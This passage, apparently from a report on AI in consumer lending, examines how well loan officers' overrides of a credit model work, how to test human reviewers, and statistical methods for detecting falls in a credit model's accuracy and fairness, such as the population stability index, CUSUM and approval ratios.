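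The officers came out ahead mainly because they lent more. Average profit divided by average credit limit was about 9.5% on the AI's terms and 8.1% on the officers'. The officers' estimated advantage depends heavily on the assumption that a borrower with half the credit limit would have borrowed half as much. In the paper's worked example, the AI recommended a limit of ¥100,000 at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved ¥200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower took ¥100,000, and the company made ¥5,933. The researchers assume that under the AI's terms the borrower would have taken only ¥50,000, for a profit of ¥3,491, so the officer appears to have added ¥2,442. But the AI's limit would have covered the full ¥100,000. If the borrower had taken that much, the company would have earned about ¥6,982 on the AI's terms, and the officer's changes would have cost it more than ¥1,000.

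Chen and colleagues defend the assumption by showing that borrowers with higher limits borrow more. That could also happen because officers give higher limits to people who ask for more. When the researchers instead assumed that people borrow a fixed amount, up to the AI's limit, their findings about when officers do well became much weaker.

### Would the AI's terms have meant fewer defaults?

The estimate also assumes that each borrower would have been just as likely to default under the AI's terms. In a conference discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Miao Liu of Boston College called this the most troubling assumption, because it implies that the AI's recommendations carry no extra information about default. If an officer doubles a loan and the borrower can't make the payments, the estimate assumes the borrower would also have defaulted on the AI's smaller loan, which makes the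 worst overrides look less harmful than they were.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. To cancel the officers' ¥1,044 advantage, the AI's terms would need to have prevented:

- about eight defaults per 100 loans, if a default costs a tenth of the AI's average credit limit
- fewer than two per 100, if it costs half

The company usually recovers at least the principal, so the first figure is probably more accurate. The assumption is therefore less damaging than it first appears for loans the AI would also have approved.

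It is harder to accept for the 61% that the AI would have refused. The researchers assume that the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate, but they use the refused applicant's repayment record for that other borrower. If the AI is any good at spotting risk, the other borrower would have repaid more reliably. The researchers repeated their main tests on loans that didn't default and mostly got the same results, but this excludes the loans in which an officer's generosity may have caused the default.

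Liu suggests estimating how the chance of late payment varies with a loan's size, interest rate and length, then using that estimate to predict the chance under the AI's terms. Another option is to look only at loans that both the officer and the AI approved.

The data also exclude every application that an officer refused, because privacy law stops the company from keeping those records. The company told the researchers that officers rarely refuse an applicant the AI has approved. Liu would like to see the number of refusals, and considers the problem small if they are below 5% of applications but serious at 20% or 30%. Officers may also approve risky applicants only when they have heard something reassuring, which would make such information look more valuable than it is.

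So the headline profit is weak evidence that officers beat the AI. The study's comparisons between kinds of override are more believable, because an error in the estimate would distort them only if it were larger for some kinds than for others.

### Favouritism, pressure and fatigue

The table shows how much the officers' contribution rose or fell in particular circumstances, in percentage points of the amount borrowed. The average contribution was 0.21 points.

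| Circumstance | Share of loans | Change in officer's contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officer notes support from the borrower's family | 12.7% | +0.46 |
| Officer explains a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5.0% | −1.00 |
| Officer is behind colleagues in number of approvals | 41.1% | −0.70 |
| Busiest hours of the day | 25.6% | −0.23 |
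| Working hours next to a public holiday | 5.0% | −0.39 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.47 |

The loss from a shared home province is several times the average gain. Peer pressure does less harm per loan but probably more in total because it is so common. The company encouraged peer pressure with a large screen that showed each officer's progress in real time.

Chen and colleagues attribute the last row to algorithm aversion. Borrowers with several debts are complicated cases that suit the AI, and officers who trust their own judgement in these cases do badly. One officer said that after more than ten years in the job, "we have better judgement than the model." But a borrower's other loans are an indirect sign of an officer's aversion, and these borrowers may simply be harder for anyone to judge.

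In the main tests, all these factors together explain only 1% to 2% of the variation between loans, so a manager who knew everything in the table would still be poor at predicting which overrides would succeed.

In July 2024, the company began to give default rates the same weight as the number of approvals when it evaluated officers. Chen and colleagues found that the penalty for a shared home province then shrank from 1.57 points to a statistically insignificant 0.31. But the effect of peer pressure grew from 0.60 to 0.94, and the busiest hours, which had made no difference before, now carried a penalty of 0.60. This is a simple before-and-after comparison, and the company also separated its loan-approval and sales departments at about that time. Still, the results suggest that rewarding officers for loan quality reduces favouritism but doesn't make them more careful when they are tired.

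### More trust without better advice

A reviewer can also change how other people respond to a decision. In the second half of the savings-bank study, Yang and colleagues gave 130 customers €100 to invest in each of ten loans. Some customers learned that their advice came from an AI, and others learned that it came from a banker who had worked with an AI. A third group got the same advice as the second but heard only about the banker.

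Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow advice from a banker working with the AI than advice from the AI alone. The difference was 21 points for riskier loans and not statistically significant for safer ones. Hiding the AI's role from customers made no significant difference, so they don't seem to have reasoned that two advisers are better than one. A follow-up online experiment suggested that emotional trust in the adviser explained the effect.

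In this case the extra trust helped customers. Both kinds of advice were right on seven of the ten loans, and customers who heard that a banker was involved ended up with about 45% more money. That figure comes from only ten loans and two branches, and customers were investing the researchers' money. They also received the bankers' most common advice, which varies less than any one banker's. The researchers warn that the same trust could hurt customers if the AI were unreliable.

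The policy researcher Ben Green makes a similar objection to oversight rules in general. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies require. Such rules can then do harm by giving officials and the public a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt a flawed system, and by shifting the blame for its mistakes from the people who built or chose it to the reviewer.

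Green's argument about governments also applies to lenders. The Joint Research Centre's participants failed at the task that the EU's AI Act gives to overseers, even with a warning on the screen. The bank customers trusted advice more because a banker was involved, even though the banker had not made it more accurate.

The best argument for keeping the duty is that removing it would leave the flawed models in use. A lender that no longer had to pay for reviewers would probably keep its model and save the money. Review can also work. Wang and colleagues' evaluators did better than the algorithm alone, and Chen and colleagues cite a 2020 field experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta in which lenders with more freedom to depart from an automated recommendation reduced their credit risk further. Overrides leave a record, which can reveal a fault in the model that nobody had looked for.

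That reply defends review that someone has tested, not a lender that names a reviewer and never checks what they achieve. Green would require institutions to show evidence that their oversight works before they use a system, which seems right for credit. The evidence so far would support using reviewers to catch misread files and wrongful refusals, but not relying on them to prevent discrimination.

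### Giving reviewers a chance to add something

The most reliable way to make review useful is to give reviewers information that the model lacks. The Zhejiang officers did best when they talked to applicants and learned about a family's support or the story behind a lawsuit. The invented lender's reviewers have 24 minutes per file, too little for a half-hour interview. With interviews, each could probably handle 10 to 12 files a day instead of 20, so five reviewers would cover 1,000 to 1,200 referrals a month instead of 2,000. That may well be a good trade for a lender whose reviewers now reread the data the model used.

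Reviewers should record why they overrode the model, naming a fact that it lacked or misread. "The June income drop was parental leave" is a reason someone can check, unlike "strong applicant". In Zhejiang, the officers' contribution was 0.37 points higher on loans with the longest comments, although having something to write probably mattered more than writing it. The Joint Research Centre's full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, also recommends that reviewers be able to justify overrides and see data on their own performance and biases.

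Requiring a written reason only for overrides makes agreeing with the model quicker, which encourages automation bias. A lender can offset this by asking for reasons on a random sample of agreements too. It can also have reviewers record their own decision on some files before they see the model's, as the German bankers did, which shows how much the model influences their decisions.

Workload limits should be hourly as well as monthly, because the Zhejiang officers did worse at the busiest times of day. A lender should also avoid public league tables of approvals, and it shouldn't set a target for the number of overrides, because too many overrides did harm in Wang and colleagues' experiment. To find the right workload limit, it can use the method in *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion*, a study of about 146,000 applications at a large Chinese bank. The study used timestamps to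 measure how long officers spent on each application, and the bank's algorithm for assigning files made some officers busier than others for reasons unrelated to the applicants. If reviewers at the invented lender spend 24 minutes on a file on quiet days and nine on busy ones, the limit is too high.

Planted test cases are files with a known answer that the lender mixes in with real ones. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Some planted files should contain an error the model has missed, such as a monthly income recorded as an annual one. Others should look odd but have a correct recommendation, because a reviewer who overrides everything unusual would otherwise get a perfect score.

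Planting five errors a month in a reviewer's files is enough to expose rubber-stamping, because a reviewer who normally catches 80% of them has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of missing all five. Telling a good reviewer from an average one takes longer. Even after a year and 60 planted errors, a score of 80% has a margin of error of ten points either way. The test covers only what is in the file, so it can't measure how well a reviewer interviews applicants, and reviewers may learn to recognise the files with planted errors.

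### Measuring whether overrides beat the model

Overrides that turn a refusal into an approval are the easiest to check, because the lender sees whether the borrower repays. Suppose a lender's reviewers approve 1,200 applicants in a year whom the model had refused, and 96 of them (8%) default. The lender breaks even at a default rate of 12.5%, so these loans look like a success. The lender earns $1,104,000 from the borrowers who repay and loses $672,000 on the others, for a profit of $432,000 before the cost of the reviews.

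But the reviewers may not deserve the credit. If the model has become too strict, almost any refused applicant with a similar score would have repaid. To find out, the lender can approve a random 300 such applicants without a review. If about 8% of them default too, the reviewers have added nothing, and the lender should fix its cut-off. If 18% default, the reviewers did pick out the better borrowers, and the test loses $132,000, which is less than the cost of a year of pointless reviews. The random loans need the same terms as the reviewed ones. Nobody knows how the loan terms affected defaults in the Zhejiang study, and making the random loans smaller would create the same problem here.

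Overrides that turn an approval into a refusal are harder to judge because the lender never learns whether the refused applicant would have repaid, which is known as the selective labels problem. The lender can avoid this problem by randomly sending half of its referral-band applications to a reviewer, letting the model decide the other half, and comparing the profit per application. Refused applications earn nothing in either half, so the lender can make the comparison without knowing whether those applicants would have repaid.

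LendingClub, a US loan platform, picked some borrowers at random for verification by a person, which created something close to an experiment. In *Second Opinions*, Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) compared borrowers with identical credit profiles in the platform's data from 2007 to 2020. Verified borrowers ended up with higher interest rates, and the increases helped predict default even after accounting for the algorithm's prediction. A higher rate can itself cause default, so the researchers used a 2016 funding shock to separate that effect from existing risk, and concluded that the reviewers had mostly spotted real risk. The study suggests that people can find signs of risk that an algorithm misses in the same data, although some of the increases may have been due to caution.

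Random assignment is slow. If a review removes one-twentieth of the expected cost of error, as assumed earlier, each review is worth about $40. Profits on individual loans vary far more than that, since one default cancels the profit from seven good loans. If the lender approves about 30% of referred applicants and 11% of those default, it needs roughly 9,000 files in each half to bring the margin of error down to $40. Collecting that many referrals takes nine months, and seeing who repays takes another year. Until then, the lender has to rely on planted cases and written reasons.

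Results for individual reviewers are noisier still. If five reviewers share the 1,200 reversed refusals equally, each has 240, and a default rate of 8% has a margin of error of more than three percentage points. So a lender can't rank a reviewer with a 7% default rate above one with a 9% rate, though it should investigate one with a 20% rate.

The lender also needs to check overrides by group, because reviewers have their own biases. *Human-Algorithmic Bias*, a study of microloan decisions, found that evaluators favoured women, partly from preference and partly because of beliefs about how women would repay. The overall approval ratio is not sensitive enough to reveal this kind of bias. Suppose the invented lender's reviewers reverse 100 refusals in a month, 90 in group A and 10 in group B. Group B's approval ratio falls only from 0.92 to 0.91, but the group accounts for 22% of refusals,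 so 22 reversals would have been proportionate. The gap might have a cause other than bias, such as fewer borderline cases in group B, and the lender can test for that by comparing applicants with similar scores.

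## Detecting a fall in a credit model's accuracy

A lender measures its credit model's accuracy by comparing predicted defaults with actual ones. The invented lender makes 6,000 loans a month, and at a 4% default rate, 240 of them should default within a year. If the rate rises to 5%, 300 should default. The count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 15 (the square root of 6,000 × 0.04 × 0.96). The 60 extra defaults are therefore about four standard deviations above the expected count, an increase that chance would cause less than once in 10,000 months.

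That is clear evidence, but it arrives a year late. By then, as in the earlier example, the lender has made about 72,000 more loans. If the fault affects them all, 720 more will default than planned. Each of those defaults leaves the lender $8,000 worse off than a repaid loan would (a $7,000 loss plus $1,000 in forgone earnings), so the delay costs about $5.8 million.

Small lenders wait even longer. A lender a tenth of the size would see 30 defaults instead of 24, which could easily be chance, and would have to pool ten months of loans to be as sure as the larger lender. Because the number of defaults matters more than the number of loans, *PaMIR* (2026), a benchmark built from public credit-default datasets, ties retraining to the number of defaults observed rather than to the calendar.

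*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explains that a model's predictions can go wrong in two ways. The mix of applicants may change, so that they no longer resemble the people in the training data. Or applicants may look the same as before, but those with a given income and debt may have become more likely to default. Most early signals can reveal only the first kind of change.

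### Early signals and what they miss

| Signal | When the lender has it | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs, such as income and existing debts | Same day | Changes in how people with the same inputs repay |
| Distribution of scores | Same day | The same, plus input changes that cancel out |
| Accuracy estimated without outcomes | Same day | Most changes in how people with the same inputs repay |
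| Disagreement with a rival model | Same day | Faults that both models share |
| Early missed payments | One to three months | Borrowers who pay at first and default later |

Input checks compare today's applicants with those in the training data, one characteristic at a time. They are fast and need few resources, but somebody still has to find out what a change means. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a new lender enters the market and runs a credit check on everyone for marketing purposes. Every applicant then has an extra enquiry on file, so the model rates them as riskier although their finances haven't changed.

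A check on scores covers all the inputs at once, but a rise in one input can offset a fall in another and leave the average score unchanged. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes how customers may also change their payment patterns to suit a bank's model. Their scores then improve even as the link between score and repayment weakens. The lender's own pricing can cause drift too, because charging risky customers more interest makes them more likely to default.

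### The population stability index

Banks usually measure a change in scores with the population stability index. The lender sorts its original applicants into score bands, finds the share of current applicants in each band, and adds up this quantity over the bands:

(actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

Suppose each of five bands held 20% of applicants when the lender built its model.

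| Band | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (safest) | 20% | 15% | 0.0144 |
| 2 | 20% | 18% | 0.0021 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 22% | 0.0019 |
| 5 (riskiest) | 20% | 25% | 0.0112 |
| Total | | | 0.0296 |

By convention, a value below 0.1 needs no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 needs investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. This lender's value is 0.03, so the lender would take no action.

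That would be wrong, because the population stability index takes no account of how risky each band is. Suppose the default risks in the five bands are 1%, 3%, 8%, 20% and 40%, and the lender approves applicants in the first three. It usually approves 60% of applicants, and 4% of those loans default. After the shift it approves 53%, or 700 fewer loans a month, and 4.3% of them default. If the shift had gone the other way, with 25% of applicants in the safest band and 15% in the riskiest, it would approve 67% and 3.7% would default. The index is 0.03 in both cases. *Probability of default pros and cons of the population stability index* (Folpmers, 2021) makes the same criticism.

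The customary thresholds have little basis. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces them to a 1994 book by Lewis, who gave them in an example without tying them to any particular size of change or number of applicants. The number of applicants matters a lot because, even if nothing has changed, the index averages roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the number of applicants. For five bands, that is 0.0004 with 10,000 applicants but 0.08 with 50. The lender's 0.03 is about 74 times the average expected by chance, so it reflects a real shift.

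In simulations with 50 applicants, ten bands and no change, Potgieter and colleagues found that the index passed 0.25 about 24% of the time. This false-alarm rate is a serious problem for any bank with a small portfolio. With 500 applicants and a real shift, equivalent to a true index of 0.1, the index passed 0.25 only 0.03% of the time. That matters less, because a true value of 0.1 should prompt an investigation rather than a rebuild.

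Standard significance tests have the opposite fault, because in large samples they flag changes too small to matter to a lender. Du Pisanie and colleagues show that a common test rejects stability, with a p-value of 0.15%, when the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. Potgieter and colleagues instead have the bank decide beforehand how far any band's share may move, then test whether the change exceeds that limit. A lender can also translate the shift into approvals and expected defaults, as above, which gives managers much more information than an index does.

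### Proxy monitoring on fraud and loan data

Proxy monitoring combines several early signals into one measure of whether a model still works. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) lists seven kinds of signal and tests three, which track scores, inputs and the model's uncertainty. The tests use 182 days of data on 590,540 online card transactions, 3.5% of which were fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple model on the first 30 days and then altered the data from the next five 30-day periods in three ways.

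| Alteration | Periods in which the signals reacted |
| --- | --- |
| Random noise added to three inputs | 5 of 5 |
| Noise added and some outcomes changed | 5 of 5 |
| Frauds relabelled as legitimate, inputs untouched | 0 of 5 |

In the last case the recorded fraud rate fell as low as 0.2%, but the three signals were identical to those from the unaltered data. This result was certain in advance, because none of the signals uses outcomes. It still matters to lenders, since a recession could change repayment in the same way before it changes what applicants put on their forms.

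The perfect detection rate in the other two cases overstates how well the monitor would work in practice. Solozobov counted a detection when the combined score differed by more than 0.05 from the score for the same period without the alteration, a comparison no firm can make with live data. The monitor also raised the alarm over harmless noise, even though it missed a change that ruined the model. In the first period with added noise, the model's F1 score, which balances missed frauds against false accusations, was 0.179, compared with 0.178 without the noise.

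The design's combined score falls as time passes without confirmed outcomes, even if every signal looks normal. A lender should likewise trust a model less when its last complete repayment record is 18 months old rather than 12.

In a companion study, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) trained a model on real LendingClub loans from 2008 and ran it on later ones up to 2018. The study used 1.37 million loans in total.

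| Year | Default rate | Stability index for scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | 13% | 0.01 |
| 2011 | 15% | 0.24 |
| 2013 | 16% | 1.03 |
| 2015 | 20% | 0.62 |
| 2017 | 27% | 0.82 |

The index peaked in 2013 and then fell while defaults kept rising. The equivalent index for the model's inputs was already 0.51 in 2009, twice the customary threshold for rebuilding a model, and it stayed above that threshold every year. No lender would keep a model for ten years, and a rising default rate doesn't prove that a model has become worse at distinguishing between borrowers. Still, anyone relying on the index for warnings would have received them constantly, with no indication of when the problem became serious.

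### Estimated accuracy and rival models

The simplest way to estimate a model's accuracy without repayment outcomes is to use its own predicted probabilities of default. If they average 4.3% across a month's approved loans, the lender should expect 4.3% of those loans to default. This works when only the mix of applicants has changed. If borrowers with the same inputs now repay at a different rate than before, the estimate fails because the probabilities are wrong.

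Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues at J.P. Morgan instead train a second model to predict where the first makes large errors (*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, 2024). They track the share of new cases that the second model flags and raise an alarm when it rises too far. A change in applicants should therefore trigger the alarm only if it brings in more people for whom the first model makes large errors.

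The second model can be poor at predicting the size of an error, as long as it roughly ranks cases from small errors to large ones. In tests on four datasets, including one on home-equity credit lines, it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors. It still caught between 40% and 90% of the high-error cases, and usually fewer than a quarter of its flags were wrong. The shifts in these tests were created by removing certain people from the training data and then gradually bringing them back, which suits the method. The guarantee against false alarms also depends on wrong flags not becoming more common after a shift. And since the second model learned from past outcomes, it would probably also miss errors caused by a recession that changes how familiar borrowers repay.

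A lender can run a second model on the same applications without letting it make decisions. If the two models normally disagree on 500 of 10,000 applications and that rises to 800, something has changed, though the count doesn't show which model is right. The disputed applications are good ones to send to a reviewer. Two models trained on the same loans may make the same errors, so the second should use different data where possible, such as bank transactions instead of a credit bureau's file.

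### Early missed payments

Missed payments are the best early signal for most lenders because they measure actual repayment. Banks often define default as three missed payments within 12 months, so each missed payment counts towards default.

Suppose that 1.5% of the invented lender's loans normally have a missed payment by the end of their third month, which is 90 loans in each monthly group. If missed payments rise in proportion to defaults, an increase in the default rate from 4% to 5% raises that number to about 112. This rise of 2.4 standard deviations is weaker evidence than the rise of four standard deviations seen after a year, but it is available nine months sooner.

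Early missed payments may not change in proportion to eventual defaults. If the lender moves the first due date to just after payday, early missed payments may fall while defaults stay the same. Borrowers might also keep up their payments for six months by borrowing elsewhere. Each year, the lender should check how well the three-month figure for missed payments predicted the 12-month figure for defaults, and update the estimated relationship if it has changed.

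### What a lender can't see in its refusals

Selective labels can hide a fall in a credit model's accuracy. If the model starts to refuse good self-employed applicants, they disappear from the repayment data, so charts of defaults won't show the error. The default rate among the remaining borrowers may even improve.

Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, could measure the gap because Monedo, an online lender, had approved 1,967 applications in Spain at random. Borrowers fell at least three months behind on 66% of these loans, compared with 39% of the 39,579 that Monedo approved in the normal way.

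The gap also distorts measures of how well a model ranks people. A common one is the AUC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. When Kozodoi and colleagues estimated it from accepted borrowers alone, their estimate was typically off by 0.12, which is large on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They reduced the error to 0.01 by giving each refused applicant a simulated outcome, drawn according to an earlier model's estimate of their risk, and averaging over many draws. The method works well for comparing models in normal times, but it is less useful for detecting drift, because the earlier model's estimates may themselves have become inaccurate.

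Retraining on approved borrowers can make a credit model worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with an example in which every applicant would repay but the model approves only the 10% who have a certain characteristic. Because all of them repay, retraining puts as much weight on the characteristic as the rules allow. Retraining on every applicant's outcome would have removed that weight, and the model would have approved everyone. They propose assuming the worst plausible outcomes for refused applicants during retraining. In a simulated lending market, this worked almost as well as having the full data, but a real lender would first need believable limits on how refused applicants might have repaid.

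### Approving some refusals at random

The direct remedy is to approve a small random sample of the applicants a lender would otherwise refuse, as in the earlier test of reviewers' overrides. The invented lender refuses 4,000 applicants a month and could approve one in 100 of them, or 40 people. Each of the 40 represents 100 such applicants, so together with the normal approvals they give an unbiased picture of everyone who applied.

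With the default risks assumed earlier, the refused applicants in bands 4 and 5 default 30% of the time on average. Each random approval has an expected loss of $1,400 (30% of $7,000, minus 70% of $1,000), so 40 of them lose an expected $56,000 a month. That is 1.4% of the roughly $4.1 million a month the lender expects to earn on its ordinary loans. A lender risks the whole loan on each random approval, but random decisions do much less harm in some other settings. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, making 8% of decisions at random lowered the collector's score by only about 0.5%.

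After a year, the lender has 480 random approvals and knows the default rate among its refusals to within about four percentage points. That is enough to tell a 20% default rate from a 30% one, but the sample is too small to study small groups. Sampling only from band 4, where the risk is 20%, cuts the cost to $24,000 a month. The model is also most likely to be wrong about applicants in this band, so sampling only from it is the better design for most lenders, even though it leaves the riskiest band unexamined.

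The ethical problem is that the lender expects many of these borrowers to default. About 12 of the 40 would do so each month, or eight if they all came from band 4, and they could be left with debts they can't pay and a damaged credit record. At Monedo, the loans of about 1,300 of the 1,967 randomly approved borrowers went bad, although some of these borrowers would have got a loan anyway. But most of the invented lender's random borrowers would repay a loan that they wanted and would otherwise have been denied. The sample can also show that a model is wrongly refusing thousands of people.

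Random approval seems defensible for applicants near the cut-off, if the lender approves only a small number and first checks that they can afford the payments. It is hard to defend for someone with a 40% chance of default. The lender could also waive late fees for this group and collect overdue payments less aggressively. It couldn't announce this in advance, because borrowers who knew might repay differently. For that reason, someone independent of the lending team should approve the plan.

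### The CUSUM procedure

Once a lender has a monthly count it trusts, it needs a rule for deciding when the count is too high. Checking each month separately catches big jumps but misses a steady small rise. The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small excesses over successive months until the total is convincing evidence of a rise.

Here is how it would work for early missed payments, where the lender expects 90 a month with a standard deviation of about 9:

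1. Choose the smallest rise worth catching, say from 90 to 100, and set an allowance of half that rise, which is 5.
2. Start a running total at zero.
3. Each month, add the count minus 95 (the expected 90 plus the allowance).
4. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
5. Raise an alarm when the total passes a limit, here 30.

| Month | Missed payments | Count minus 95 | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
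| 1 | 93 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 88 | −7 | 0 |
| 3 | 101 | +6 | 6 |
| 4 | 97 | +2 | 8 |
| 5 | 108 | +13 | 21 |
| 6 | 92 | −3 | 18 |
| 7 | 106 | +11 | 29 |
| 8 | 104 | +9 | 38 (alarm) |

No single month is even two standard deviations above 90, so a manager checking each month separately would probably have let them all pass. The total was last at zero in month 2, which suggests that the rise began in month 3. The lender can use that date to decide which loans to examine first.

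The limit sets the balance between false alarms, which are warnings when the model has not got worse, and detection delay, the time from the model getting worse to the warning. These are approximate averages for the same chart:

| Limit | Time between false alarms | Delay if the count rises to 100 | Delay if it rises to 112 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 4 years | 4 to 5 months | 2 months |
| 30 | 12 years | 6 to 7 months | 2 to 3 months |
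| 40 | 39 years | 8 to 9 months | 3 months |

Raising the limit from 20 to 40 makes false alarms about ten times rarer. It adds only a month to the delay in detecting a large rise, but nearly doubles the delay for a small one. If each chart gives one false alarm in 12 years, a lender with 20 such charts for different products, regions and groups of applicants would get one or two a year. False alarms matter far less if they lead to an investigation than if they halt lending.

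With a limit of 30, the lender would detect a rise in defaults from 4% to 5% about five or six months after the rise began, including the three months before missed payments show up. By then the lender would have made 30,000 to 36,000 loans, instead of 72,000.

These figures assume that each month's count is independent of the last. But a rise in interest rates or a run of holiday spending can increase missed payments for several months in a row, which makes false alarms more frequent. The lender should adjust the expected count for the season and test the chart on several years of its own past data before relying on it.

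### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

An ordinary significance test run once has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the lender runs it on each new month's loans, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. CUSUM makes false alarms infrequent, but it is certain to produce one if it runs for long enough. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines a stricter standard, which caps the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

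The test is easiest to understand as a bet. Someone starts with $1 and bets on each loan that the default rate is 5% rather than 4%. Each default multiplies the money by 1.25 (5% divided by 4%), and each repayment multiplies it by about 0.99 (95% divided by 96%). If the true rate is still 4%, the bet is fair and the money doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of it ever reaching $20 is then at most one in 20. So the lender can check after every loan, raise an alarm at $20, and keep the risk of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5%.

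If the true rate is 5%, a month's group with 300 defaults turns $1 into about $1,400. The money typically passes $20 after about 2,500 loans, less than half the group. These tests remove the penalty for frequent checking, but the lender still has to wait for those loans to mature. It could bet on early missed payments instead, but the guarantee would then cover only missed payments.

A long run of normal months makes the betting approach slow to detect a fall in accuracy. One normal month with 240 defaults reduces $1 to about a tenth of a cent, and after a year of normal months it would take about 11 bad ones to get back to $1. Starting a new bet from time to time shortens the delay, but each new bet adds its own 5% risk of a false alarm. CUSUM can be seen as an extreme version of this fix, in which the money resets to $1 whenever it would fall lower. This is why CUSUM reacts faster after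 a long quiet spell, and also why it can't guarantee that it will never raise a false alarm. CUSUM is probably the more practical choice for a model that a lender expects to run for years, while the betting approach suits a fixed period, such as a new model's first year.

Other tests measure the model's error directly. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), by Podkopaev and Ramdas, describes a test based on a range for the current error rate that stays valid at every moment. The test raises an alarm only when the bottom of that range exceeds the top of the range for the original error rate by more than a margin the user chooses. A lender could set the margin at half a percentage point to avoid alarms about increases too small to matter.

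All these rules leave a model running until there is strong evidence against it. A lender could instead stop the model unless the data show that its error rate is acceptable. However, *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) points out that such a rule can switch to the fallback even when the model is safe, because the estimate is too imprecise to prove it. This would happen often in lending because outcomes arrive a year late.

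A lender also can't tell a bad model from a bad economy by counting defaults. In a recession, defaults may rise for everyone while the model still ranks borrowers correctly, and the lender may only need a stricter cut-off. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) proposes a test that takes the number of defaults each month as given and examines which borrowers defaulted. If 300 loans default and the model had rated most of them as risky, its ranking still works. If the defaults are spread evenly across safe and risky scores, changing the cut-off won't help, and the lender needs a different model.

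## Detecting a fall in fairness

A model can become less fair while losses and total lending look normal, as the earlier fall in group B's approvals showed. Suppose the invented lender's approval rate rises from 61% to 62.5% in group A and falls from 56% to 50% in group B. The lender still approves 6,000 loans a month, with 5,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B, and 4% of the 6,000 still default. But the approval ratio has fallen from 0.92 to 0.80.

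### Three measures and when they arrive

| Measure | What the lender compares | When it can know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval ratio | Approval rates in the two groups | Same day |
| Calibration by group | Predicted and actual defaults among each group's borrowers | About a year, or a few months using early missed payments |
| Gap in wrongful refusals | Share of each group's creditworthy applicants that it refused | A year after approving some refusals at random, otherwise never |

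The lender can calculate the approval ratio from decisions and group membership alone, but one month's figure is partly due to chance. To find the margin of error, the lender estimates the variance of the ratio's logarithm by dividing each group's refusal rate by its number of approvals and adding the results: 0.375/5,000 + 0.5/1,000 = 0.000575. The square root gives a standard error of 0.024, and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.76 to 0.84. The usual 0.92 is far outside that interval, so something has changed.

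A lender with a tenth of the applications would get an interval of 0.69 to 0.93. Because that includes 0.92, the lender couldn't rule out chance and would need to pool several months of applications to be sure.

A model is calibrated by group if its predicted risks match actual defaults in each group. If the model predicts a 4% default rate for group B's 1,000 loans in a month, the lender expects 40 defaults. If only 28 borrowers default, the model may be overstating group B's risk and refusing people it should approve. A shortfall of 12 is about two standard deviations, which could be chance, but three such months in a row would be hard to explain by chance.

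The gap in wrongful refusals is closest to what most people mean by unfairness, and it is the hardest to measure. Suppose 70% of refused applicants in both groups would have repaid. In group A, the lender refuses 2,100 people who would have repaid and approves 4,800 who do, so it wrongly refuses 30% of its creditworthy applicants. In group B, it refuses 700 and approves 960, so it wrongly refuses 42%. Because of selective labels, the lender can learn the 70% figure only by approving a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. A sample of one in 100 would include about 120 people from group B in a year, enough to estimate the 12-point gap to within 3 points. But the lender would have to wait another year to see who repaid.

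### Why the measures conflict

The model in this example is at least roughly calibrated. In both groups, 4% of approved applicants default and 30% of refused applicants would have defaulted. It still refuses far more of group B's good applicants, because more of group B have scores that lead to refusal.

To cut group B's wrongful refusals to 30%, the lender would have to approve about 240 more of its applicants each month. If those applicants have a 20% risk of default, approving them would cost an expected $146,000 a month. The lender would also be using a looser cut-off for group B than for group A. Better engineering can't remove this choice entirely, because Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that, outside narrow conditions, a score can't be calibrated and also have equal error rates in groups that default at different rates.

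The conflict between the measures is smaller for monitoring than for design. To find out whether its model has got worse, a lender can track all three measures against their past values without deciding which one is correct. It can then investigate whichever changes first, which will nearly always be the approval ratio.

### The four-fifths convention as a trigger

Many firms treat an approval ratio below 0.8 as a warning. The convention comes from US guidelines on hiring, and *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) points out that US credit law does not adopt it.

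A threshold of 0.80 is a poor automatic trigger by itself. A lender whose ratio falls from 0.92 to 0.81 gets no warning, although it has nearly the same problem as the invented lender. If the true ratio is exactly 0.80, whether the alarm goes off each month depends on chance. A lender with 1,000 applications a month and a steady ratio of 0.92 would still see a figure below 0.80 about once every four years for each pair of groups it monitors.

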